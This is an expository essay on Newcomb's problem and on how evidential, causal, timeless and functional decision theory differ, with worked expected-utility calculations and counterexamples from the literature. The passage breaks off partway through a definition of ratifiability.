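# Can evidential and timeless decision theory be unified, and where does each part from causal decision theory?

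## Newcomb's problem and the two rules it divides

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her acts will lead to. Under both of its main theories, she should pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is roughly the act whose possible results are best on average, but the theories differ on which probabilities go into the average. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses what she should expect on learning that she had performed the act, while causal decision theory (CDT) uses what the act would bring about. In most everyday choices, the two theories recommend the same act. Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice, is the standard case where they differ, and philosophers have argued over it for more than fifty years.

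### The puzzle

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever is inside. A predictor with an excellent record has already studied her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in box B if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both. She knows all of this, including that nothing she does now can change the contents of either box.

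| | Box B is full (forecast: one box) | Box B is empty (forecast: two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick remarked that year that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people split about evenly over which choice it is. He returned to the puzzle in a 1974 essay and a 1993 book, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0% chose two boxes, 31.2% chose one, and nearly 30% gave neither answer.

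The case for taking only box B rests on past outcomes. Of the people who have faced this predictor before, nearly all the one-boxers left with a million and nearly all the two-boxers left with a thousand. Since the agent wants only money, the argument goes, it should take only box B.

The case for taking both boxes compares the two acts within each column of the table. If box B is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 either way, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* one-boxing. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, includes a version of this argument that goes back to Nozick. In it, a friend who wishes the agent well has looked inside box B. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both boxes.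 The agent already knows this, so it seems perverse to do the opposite.

An evidential agent has to grant every step about the friend. She would take both boxes herself if she could see inside. But she must deny that this settles what to do when she can't see inside, which is a real weakness in her position. Two-boxers also have a difficulty, because they must explain why people who reason as they do end up poor. They usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that the one-boxers who got rich had better options. Those one-boxers were choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, while the two-boxers were choosing between $1,000 and nothing. The textbook chapter compares the rich one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than the people in economy, although the ticket did not make them rich.

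That comparison is weaker than it looks. A passenger knows her bank balance, so buying the ticket tells her nothing new about it. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what is in box B, and her choice is very good evidence about it. The two theories disagree about whether evidence of that kind should count in a decision.

### Expected utility

A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), a monograph from what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in which chocolate ice cream has utility 10, vanilla 5 and no ice cream 0. A 30% chance of vanilla then has an expected utility of 1.5 and beats a 10% chance of chocolate, which has 1. A 50% chance of chocolate has an expected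 utility of 5 and beats a 90% chance of vanilla, which has 4.5.

The probabilities have to vary with the act. Suppose a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she shouldn't study. Her argument has the same form as the dominance argument for two-boxing, and it is plainly wrong because studying makes passing more likely. In the textbook chapter's version, studying and passing has utility 1, studying and failing −8, passing without studying 5, and failing without studying −2. She has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

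Dominance is therefore a safe guide only when the states in the columns are independent of the act, and the two theories define independence differently. Evidential theorists require that the act carry no information about the state, while causal theorists require that the act have no influence on it. Exam results fail both tests, but the contents of box B fail only the evidential one.

Conditional probability is the tool that measures information. The probability of a state S given an act A is

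P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A),

a definition that applies only when P(A) is above zero. It records how far A is a sign of S, for whatever reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the gap between sign and cause with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence that the coin favours heads, and so raises the probability of heads on the next toss, but the one toss does nothing to the other.

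### Seeing a wet pavement and making one

Stating the causal rule with the same precision requires a notation for what influences what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied one, the causal graph, which consists of variables with arrows between them. Each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects, and no chain of arrows returns to the variable where it started.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with one of Pearl's examples, a pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether someone has the sprinkler on. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The graph amounts to a claim about probabilities: to predict any variable from what comes before it, one needs only its direct causes. Anyone who knows about the rain and the sprinkler can ignore the season when judging whether the pavement is wet. So the probability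 of a complete state of affairs is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet).

Multiplying Yudkowsky's figures gives a probability of about 4.8% that it is summer (25%), no rain falls (80% in summer), the sprinkler is on (30%), the pavement is wet as a result (99%) and it is slippery when wet (80%).

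Now suppose it is summer and someone sees that the pavement is wet. Rain becomes more likely, because rain wets pavements. For simplicity, assume the pavement is wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler runs. If rain has a 20% chance and the sprinkler independently has a 30% chance of running, the pavement is wet 44% of the time, and the probability of rain given a wet pavement is 0.20 / 0.44, or about 45%. *Conditioning* means revising all one's probabilities in this way, as one would on learning that something is true.

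Suppose instead that she empties a bucket of water over the pavement. It is just as wet and slippery, but she has learned nothing about the weather, so the probability of rain stays at 20%. Pearl calls this an *intervention*. In the graph, it means deleting the arrows that run into "wet" and setting that variable by hand. In the product, it means removing only the factor P(wet | rain, sprinkler). The resulting probability of rain is written P(rain | do(wet)), to distinguish it from P(rain | wet).

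Conditioning needs only a table of probabilities, but intervening also needs the causal graph, which the table does not determine. The link between rain and wet pavements would look the same in a record of past days whether rain wetted pavements, wet pavements caused rain, or some third thing, a *common cause*, produced both. Experiments can distinguish these hypotheses, since pouring water on the pavement does not bring rain, whereas seeding the clouds does wet the pavement. Some philosophers prefer EDT partly because it does not need this extra causal information. The notion of a cause is much more contentious than probabilistic independence, which has an exact definition.

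### The two rules

With U(o) for the utility of outcome o and a sum over all the outcomes, the rules are:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: choose the act a with the highest Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The two rules calculate expected utility in the same way, except that evidential decision theory conditions on the act, while causal decision theory conditions on do(act), which represents the act as an intervention. An evidential agent therefore reasons from her act to its likely causes as well as its effects, just as she would infer from a wet pavement that it had probably rained. A causal agent reasons only from her act to its effects, as she would if she had wet the pavement herself with a bucket of water.

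*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example of how odd reasoning backward from an act to its causes can be. A rational agent can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If an onlooker learned that she had taken the $1, he would suspect she had a good reason, perhaps that a man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. Causal theorists hold that a person deciding what to do needs the second kind of reasoning.

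Pearl's graphs are a convenient way to put this, but they came late. Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its classic statement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The idea behind CDT first appeared in a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis, which proposed that an agent weigh outcomes by the probability of conditionals such as "if I were to take one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing". Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out the proposal in print in 1978. They distinguished what they called an act's value, which measures how welcome the news of the act would be, from its utility, which measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. Lewis and Brian Skyrms soon produced versions of CDT that do without such conditionals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all these versions give the same advice in Newcomb's problem.

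### Newcomb's problem worked both ways

Suppose that utility equals dollars and that the predictor is 99% accurate, meaning it is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. A good overall record would not be enough because, as Yudkowsky points out, if everyone so far had taken one box, a predictor that always put the million in would have a perfect record without predicting anything.

For the evidential agent, box B is full with probability 0.99 given that she takes it alone, and with probability 0.01 given that she takes both:

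One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 for the evidential agent's one-boxing, evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 in the same calculation for another agent.) The calculation assumes that she gives each act some chance. If she were already certain that she would take both boxes, the probability of a full box given one-boxing would be undefined, and she could not compare the two acts.

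If the predictor's accuracy is q, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q, and taking two is worth 1,001,000(1 − q) + 1,000q, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q. One box is worth more when q is greater than 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At these stakes, a modestly perceptive acquaintance could play the predictor, which largely answers the complaint that the puzzle is science fiction.

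The causal agent needs a graph. Her disposition, the state of mind that the predictor studied, has an arrow to the prediction and another to her act. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of box B, and her act and those contents together produce the payoff. Her disposition is thus a common cause of the act and the contents, and no arrow runs from the act to the box. When she intervenes on the act, she deletes the arrow from her disposition to it, and the correlation between act and box goes with that arrow. The probability that box B is full is then some number p whichever act she considers:

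One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is and however accurate the predictor. Some philosophers think a perfect predictor changes this, since the only possible payoffs are then $1,000,000 and $1,000. Howard Sobel argued that it doesn't, because a person who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

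We can compare the two sets of figures at three values of the causal agent's credence that the box is full.

| | EDT | CDT, p = 1% | CDT, p = 50% | CDT, p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $10,000 | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Two boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 | $991,000 |

A causal agent who understands her own reasoning can see that she will take both boxes, and that the predictor will have foreseen this, so her p should be about 1%. In that column, she and the evidential agent agree that taking both boxes is worth $11,000. They disagree only about the value of taking one box, which she is not going to do. She thinks that if she took one box, she would probably find it empty, while the evidential agent thinks that, on the supposition that she takes one box, it is probably full. For an agent confident of taking one box (the last column), the two rules agree on the value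 of taking one box and disagree on what taking both would have been worth.

The theories differ over what an agent should suppose would change if she chose otherwise. Under EDT she supposes changes in everything that the act is evidence for, including the past, while under CDT she supposes changes only in what the act causes. Each theory seems wrong in some cases. To many people, EDT seems right in Newcomb's problem but wrong when, for example, a harmful gene also gives people a taste for chewing gum, and an agent following EDT gives up harmless gum to avoid evidence that she has the gene.

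### A third rule

Under a third rule, timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the abstract computation that her decision carries out. An accurate predictor has in effect already run that computation, so when the agent supposes a different output, she also supposes a different prediction. She therefore takes one box.

Yudkowsky introduced timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010. In 2017 he and Nate Soares published its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function.

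EDT and TDT both take one box and forgo the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT's method as very unlike EDT's and closer to CDT's. Their formula supports this, since it keeps CDT's "do" but applies it to the output of the decision function instead of the physical act. In a footnote, they also give an evidential version, in which the agent conditions on that output, but they set it aside because nobody has a satisfactory definition of probability conditional on a false statement of logic. If someone found one, it is an open question whether the evidential and timeless agents would take one box for the same reason or still only happen to agree.

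## Causal decision theory and the computation it leaves out

Functional decision theory applies the causal theorist's "do" to the output of a computation. This is only worthwhile if something is wrong with the causal graph of Newcomb's problem. The main complaint is that the graph contains only physical events, while a prediction can match a choice for a reason that no list of physical events captures.

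### What a causal agent holds fixed

Yudkowsky adds clock times to CDT's causal graph of Newcomb's problem. At 7:00 the predictor examines the agent's state of mind, at 7:30 it fills box B or leaves it empty, and at 8:00 the agent chooses. Her state of mind at 7:00 causes both the prediction and her act, and her intervention at 8:00 cuts only the arrow from that state to her act. If she is sure that a perfect predictor has recognised her as a causal agent, she assigns zero probability to box B being full, whichever act she considers.

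The dominance argument for taking both boxes has five premises:

1. Box B is either full or empty.
2. If it is full, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. If it is empty, taking both boxes also pays $1,000 more.
4. Nothing the agent does at 8:00 has any causal influence on whether it is full.
5. If one act is better than another whether or not some proposition is true, and the choice cannot causally affect whether it is true, then the agent should prefer the better act.

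The first three premises come from the payoff table, and nearly everyone grants the fourth because the puzzle stipulates it. The dispute is over the final premise, the dominance principle, in which an evidential theorist would replace "cannot causally affect" with "carries no information about". Causal theorists defend their version with cases such as the friend who has looked inside the box. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment gives a variant in which the friend is the agent herself. She knows that she would take both boxes if she knew what was in box B, and it seems that she should defer to her better-informed self.

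The word "do" leaves open exactly what stays fixed, and the founders of CDT spelled it out in different ways, which Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sets side by side. Gibbard and Harper weight each outcome by the probability of a conditional:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

Here V(O) is the value of outcome O, and A □→ O means "if I were to do A, O would result". In Newcomb's problem, the probability of "if I were to take one box, I would get a million" equals the probability that box B is already full.

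This works only on a particular reading of "if I were to". On Lewis's 1979 account, we imagine a world whose history matches the actual one until the choice or shortly before it. A breach of the laws of nature, just large enough to make the agent act differently, then occurs, and the world obeys the laws from then on. The agent's state at 7:00 is therefore the same in the imagined world, and so is the prediction. The breach seems harmless here, but it causes trouble in cases where agents bet on the laws of nature.

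Gibbard and Harper's formula also needs there to be a fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow's example of how it can fail is a $100 ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, each gets probability zero, and buying the ticket looks no worse than declining it. Lewis's own formula avoids this:

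U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. For Lewis, it states what the objective chances would be if she performed each of her available acts. The two that matter in Newcomb's problem are "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". P(K) is not conditional on the act, so she does not become more confident that the box is full when she supposes that she takes it alone. Skyrms used the same formula but took each K to describe the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence when she decides. Gallow shows that the three versions agree whenever it is determinate which state each act would lead to, given some technical assumptions about how to describe outcomes.

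A dependency hypothesis could in principle include "that distant machine's output would vary with mine". Lewis's reading of conditionals excludes it, because the agent has no more influence over the distant machine than over the past.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's argument that something is missing starts with two pocket calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Each is about to multiply 678 by 987 and show the result at 5 p.m. on the same Tuesday, so no signal can pass between them in time. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and is satisfied that they will do this multiplication correctly. She has not worked out the answer. A trustworthy source has told her that it is either 669186 or 669168, and she thinks the two equally likely. (The first is correct.)

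She might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669186, and $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the one on Neptune shows 669168. She should not pay even ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if both happen, but she should pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if at least one happens, since one of them must. If she treated the two screens as independent, she would value the $100 ticket at $25, which is far too much, and the $2.10 ticket at about $1.58, which is too little.

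Correlations between distant events usually disappear once we know their common cause. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes down the number and sends sealed copies to Mongolia and Neptune, where two people each roll another die and add the number in the envelope. Their totals are correlated, but anyone who has seen the number in the envelope learns nothing about one total from the other. Causal graphs assume this kind of independence. If neither of two variables affects the other, then once we know the direct causes of both, our remaining uncertainty about one should be independent of our remaining uncertainty about the other. If it isn't, the graph is missing something. For example, if two separate coins matched on a thousand tosses in a row, we would look for a connection between them.

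The calculators have a physical common cause, perhaps the factory that made them, but the observer has already inspected everything the factory put into them and still expects the screens to match. Her remaining uncertainty is logical, meaning that she is unsure what follows from things she already knows. To represent it, Yudkowsky adds a variable for the unknown output of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. Timeless decision theory later makes this *computation node* the object of choice. The node represents a gap in the observer's knowledge, so an observer who knew every consequence of her beliefs would not need it. Yudkowsky specifies that he is not positing an abstract number that physically acts on the screens.

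The example makes a good case that someone who hasn't done the sum will get the wrong odds from a graph of physical events alone. It does not by itself refute CDT, because a causal theorist can add a node for the computation, agree that the screens will match, and still cut her own act off from its causes when she decides what to do. Yudkowsky says that people can use his graphs without accepting his decision rule. To refute CDT, he also needs to claim that an agent's decision can be the output of a computation that runs in more than one place, and that ignoring the other places leads her to choose badly.

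He supports the first claim with an imaginary agent called Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. Partway through a Newcomb experiment, the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings and run the copy on the same recorded instructions to see which boxes it takes. They can predict Andy's choice this way without any mysterious insight, just as they could predict one calculator's answer by running the same sum on another.

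### Playing against an exact copy

The second claim is easiest to assess in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program that wants money only for herself. Someone makes a perfect copy of her, moves it light-years away and gives both programs identical inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 ("cooperate") or take $1,000 for herself ("defect").

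| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the forecast. Defecting dominates, so a causal agent defects. If she is 99% confident that her copy will defect, she values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000.

But unless a computer malfunctions, two of the four outcomes cannot happen, because the copy presses whichever button she presses, just as any word she wrote on her wall would also appear on the copy's wall. Either both get a million dollars or both get a thousand, and she knows this before she chooses. The $10,000 is a weighted average of a million dollars and nothing, yet she knows that she will not get nothing if she cooperates.

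A causal agent can agree that the copy will match her and still deny that this gives her a reason to cooperate, since she has no influence over what the copy does and gains $1,000 by defecting either way. Her position is consistent but hard to accept, because she gives up almost a million dollars by treating the copy as independent of her when it is not independent in any useful sense.

Causal theorists have a stronger case when the two agents are less alike. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes two suspects who each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. Suppose one suspect is 80% confident that her partner will do whatever she does. Her expected sentence is then 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 if she confesses, so evidential decision theory recommends silence. As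 *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains, defenders of CDT reply that her silence would only be good news about her partner. That reply is more plausible here than in the case of the copy, because two people can have similar temperaments without carrying out the same reasoning.

### Rewards, simulations and commitments

When one-boxers point out that they end up with more money, causal theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. In Yudkowsky's version of the reply, Newcomb's problem is no different from one in which a superintelligence pays people for believing that the sky is green. The belief might be worth acquiring, but it would still be false. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, makes the same argument.

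The reply is right that wealth alone doesn't settle the matter, since for any decision theory one can invent a problem that pays people simply for using a different one. But the green sky is a poor comparison, because there the payment is for holding a belief, whatever the person goes on to do. Newcomb's predictor pays according to a forecast of one act, regardless of the reasoning behind it, so someone who took only box B out of a superstition about transparent boxes would also get the million. In the case of the copy, nobody is rewarding anyone for being irrational.

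Another reply keeps CDT and changes what the agent believes about her own situation. If the predictor works by simulating her in enough detail, she can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the prediction. Let r be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares about the money that the original will receive. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation, and taking both gains $1,000 if she is the original. One-boxing is better when r × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − r) × 1,000, which means r is above 1/1,001. So an orthodox causal agent would take one box if she thought there was at least a one in a thousand chance that she was the simulation.

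This reply does not rescue CDT in general, because it depends on how the predictor works and what the agent wants. A predictor might work from a brain scan or a record of past choices, without running anything that could be mistaken for the agent. A simulated agent who wants money only for herself does not care what the original receives. In the case of the copy, a causal agent who is unsure which of the two programs she is still defects, because either way her button sends money only to the other one.

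Suppose that before 7:00 the agent can irrevocably resolve to take only box B. The resolution would cause the predictor to fill the box, so under CDT she should make it, and even pay for the chance to do so. Yudkowsky uses this to give a preliminary answer to Nozick's question of why anyone should follow the dominance principle in the chewing-gum case but not in Newcomb's problem. The two problems differ by CDT's own standards, because no resolution will change a causal agent's genes, so she has no reason to bind herself in advance to give up gum.

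In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent sees no benefit in resolving to take one box after the prediction has been made. If she changes her own dispositions on Tuesday, she will make herself take one box from predictors who examine her later, but both boxes from a predictor who examined her on Monday, even if all of them are equally accurate. Likewise, she would commit to cooperating with a copy of herself only if she could do so before the copying.

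### Selling boxes to a causal agent

In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent at least leaves with $1,000. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a case in which the agent voluntarily loses money. A seller offers the agent two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate.

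Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of holding the $3. On average it contains $0.75, and he loses $0.25. An evidential agent declines both boxes.

A causal agent works from his present credences about the prediction. Let p₀ be his credence that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, and p₁ and p₂ his credences that she predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2. Each box holds money unless she predicted he would buy it, so box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 50% or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he buys.

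The causal decision theorist does not walk away, even if he foresees the loss. According to *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, an online exchange about the argument, the $0.75 is an estimate conditional on taking the box, and CDT does not use conditional estimates of things the agent can't affect. Resolving to decline only makes the boxes more attractive, because the more confident he is that he will buy nothing, the more confident he becomes that both are full.

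So far the buyer loses money only on average, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. On Monday the buyer forecasts his Tuesday purchase as he would any other event, and he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

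To escape by being unpredictable, the causal agent would have to be completely unpredictable, because a seller who is right 51% of the time can still profit by putting between $2 and about $2.04 in the boxes instead of $3. A program cannot manage this if the seller has read its code. People are not very good at it either. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. Tossing a coin would help if the seller allowed it, but she can announce that she will empty both boxes if she sees him toss one. The toss would then cause the penalty, so a causal agent would take it into account and not toss the coin.

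Some causal theorists require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best to the agent once he is confident of making it. This doesn't help, since none of his three options is ratifiable. If he is confident of taking box 1, he prefers box 2, and if he is confident of declining, he prefers to buy.

He might instead follow the policy he would have committed to beforehand. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20 on Monday, but he would still buy a box in the version with a single decision. It is unclear how far back "beforehand" goes. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen at her first decision, she takes one box, but only because the peppermint gave her a decision to make before the scan. Evidential agents have a similar problem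 when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, since they would pay to commit to one-boxing before they look but would take both boxes afterwards. Changing one's mind over time is therefore not enough to condemn CDT. The sure loss is harder to excuse, because nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify a change of view.

The most promising repair gives up the assumption that the buyer has a single set of credences. He could consider several, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by whichever makes it look worst. He would then decline to buy, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". That seems fair as a verdict on the orthodox formula, but this repair suggests that two-boxing itself can survive. (Causal theories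 that take one box, such as Wolfgang Spohn's, also avoid the loss.)

### Bets on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed constructed cases that need no predictor at all. In one that Kment discusses, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that she will not raise her arm now. She must take one of two bets:

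| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false, and she has no influence over what happened yesterday or the laws of nature, so a causal agent raises it. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that she should keep it down.

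A causal theorist could blame the loss on Lewis's assumption that the laws would have been slightly breached had she acted otherwise. If we instead hold the laws fixed and let the past differ slightly, P would have been false had she raised her arm, and CDT gives the right answer. Kment replies with a different bet, on whether yesterday's actual state, combined with whatever the laws are, guarantees that her arm stays down. That proposition stays fixed when she imagines acting otherwise, and the causal agent loses again.

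Adam Elga turned cases of this kind into a proof, which *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) sets out and tries to answer. Suppose an agent is very confident in D, a deterministic theory of nature. Let H be the proposition that the early universe was in a state that, according to D, leads to her raising her hand. In one problem, she wins a prize for raising her hand if D is true, or the same prize for keeping it down if D is false. Since she is confident in D, it seems she should raise it. In the other problem, she gets a large sum if H is true, whatever she does, and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the laws of nature in place of the predictor, so a causal agent keeps her hand down.

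Elga shows that no single set of credences supports both choices. Write P_up and P_down for her credences on the supposition that she raises her hand or keeps it down:

- With her hand up, D can be true only if H is, so P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H).
- She keeps her hand down for any bonus, however small, so P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H).
- With her hand down, H can be true only if D is false, so P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D).

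So P_up(D) is no greater than P_down(not D). Raising her hand to bet on D is then no better than keeping it down to bet against D, which contradicts the verdict in the first problem.

Fusco challenges the assumption that the agent brings the same credences to both problems. She draws on Skyrms's account, in which an agent's confidence about what she will do shifts as she deliberates. Because the agent trusts the laws to have predicted her correctly whatever she does, those shifts also change her view of what they predicted. The two problems offer different payoffs, so the agent need not evaluate them with the same credences. This would free CDT from Elga's contradiction, but it doesn't help with Ahmed's bet, where raising the arm is worth $9 more at every credence in P, or with the buyer of the boxes, who finds one of them worth buying whatever his credences are.

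Kment concedes more. He thinks an agent should evaluate her options as EDT does on the assumption that facts outside her causal influence determine her act, and as CDT does on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the two results, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is. This requires him to restrict the dominance principle, and he does not claim to have dealt with every counterexample to CDT. Under his rule, she keeps her arm down in Ahmed's bet. The rule also seems to favour cooperating with an exact copy, since a program that knows it is deterministic can be sure that its code and inputs already determine which button it will press.

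## Evidential decision theory and the correlations it does not break

Causal decision theory runs into problems by ignoring correlations between an agent's act and things she cannot influence. Critics of evidential decision theory object that it does the opposite, letting such correlations guide an agent even when they come from a common cause and she cannot use them to get a better outcome. The usual example is a gene that causes both a disease and a habit.

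### Gum, genes and throat abscesses

Yudkowsky imagines a study in which people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study explains why. Many chewers carry a gene that makes them prone to abscesses and also makes them chew gum. The chewing itself helps, because it produces saliva that kills the bacteria. The second study gives these death rates:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
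|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows. Yudkowsky also gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for abstainers, but these cannot be averages of the figures in the table, because the highest rate there for chewers is 89% and the lowest for abstainers is 11%. If we instead assume that half the population has the gene, and that 95% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers chew gum, then 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers have the gene.

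An agent who conditions on her act, using only these statistics, gets:

Chew: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% ≈ 85%

Abstain: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11% ≈ 15%

An agent who intervenes on her act keeps the chance of having the gene at 50% either way:

Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

Abstain: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

The evidential agent gives up gum and the causal agent chews it. Their expected utility calculations differ only in the probability they assign to the gene, which is P(gene | act) for the evidential agent and P(gene) for the causal agent. Nearly everyone thinks the causal agent is right, since giving up gum would remove some protection without changing her genes.

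Philosophers more often tell the story with a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky avoids that version because smoking does cause cancer, and readers find that hard to forget. Nozick's 1969 paper already contained problems of the same kind, and Gibbard and Harper thought they had the same structure as Newcomb's problem. If so, anyone who takes one box because of what that choice indicates should also refuse the gum. Many evidential theorists answer that EDT, properly applied, recommends chewing.

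### Noticing the craving

The gene presumably makes people chew by making them want gum, and a person can notice that she wants gum before she decides whether to have any. This is the idea behind the *tickle defence*. Suppose that 95% of carriers and 5% of everyone else feel a craving, and that the gene affects chewing only through it. Suppose too that nearly everyone with the craving chews and nearly everyone without it abstains. The survey would look much the same as before, but an agent who has checked whether she has the craving faces these risks:

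| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Craving (95% chance of the gene) | 85% | 95% |
| No craving (5% chance of the gene) | 12% | 15% |

Her craving is evidence that she has the gene. Once she notices it, chewing gives her no further evidence about the gene, so philosophers say that the craving *screens off* the act from the gene. Chewing is then evidence only that her throat will be protected, so an evidential agent chews without having to consider what causes what.

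Not every hidden cause produces a feeling that people can notice. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that a rational agent always has a substitute, namely her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which came to be called a *metatickle*. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes the assumption that carries the argument. Eells supposed that a common cause gets a rational person to act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she knows this. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, who rejects the defence, reduces it to three premises:

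1. A rational agent's choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and her deliberation, and she knows that it does.
2. She is aware of those beliefs and desires and of how she is deliberating, or at least aware enough.
3. If she sometimes fails to do what she has chosen, her slips are as likely to go one way as the other, with the gene or without it.

Write R for a full description of her beliefs and desires. The first two premises are meant to give

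P(gene | she chooses gum, R) = P(gene | she chooses no gum, R).

EDT evaluates acts, however, and an act can come apart from the choice behind it. The third premise closes that gap and gives

P(gene | she chews, R) = P(gene | she does not chew, R).

Given R, the evidential and causal calculations then agree.

Richard Jeffrey tried a related idea, a requirement that choices be ratifiable. As Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, explains it, we separate the decision to do something from the doing of it. Write a* for the decision to do a. Then a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

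expected utility of a given a* ≥ expected utility of b given a*,

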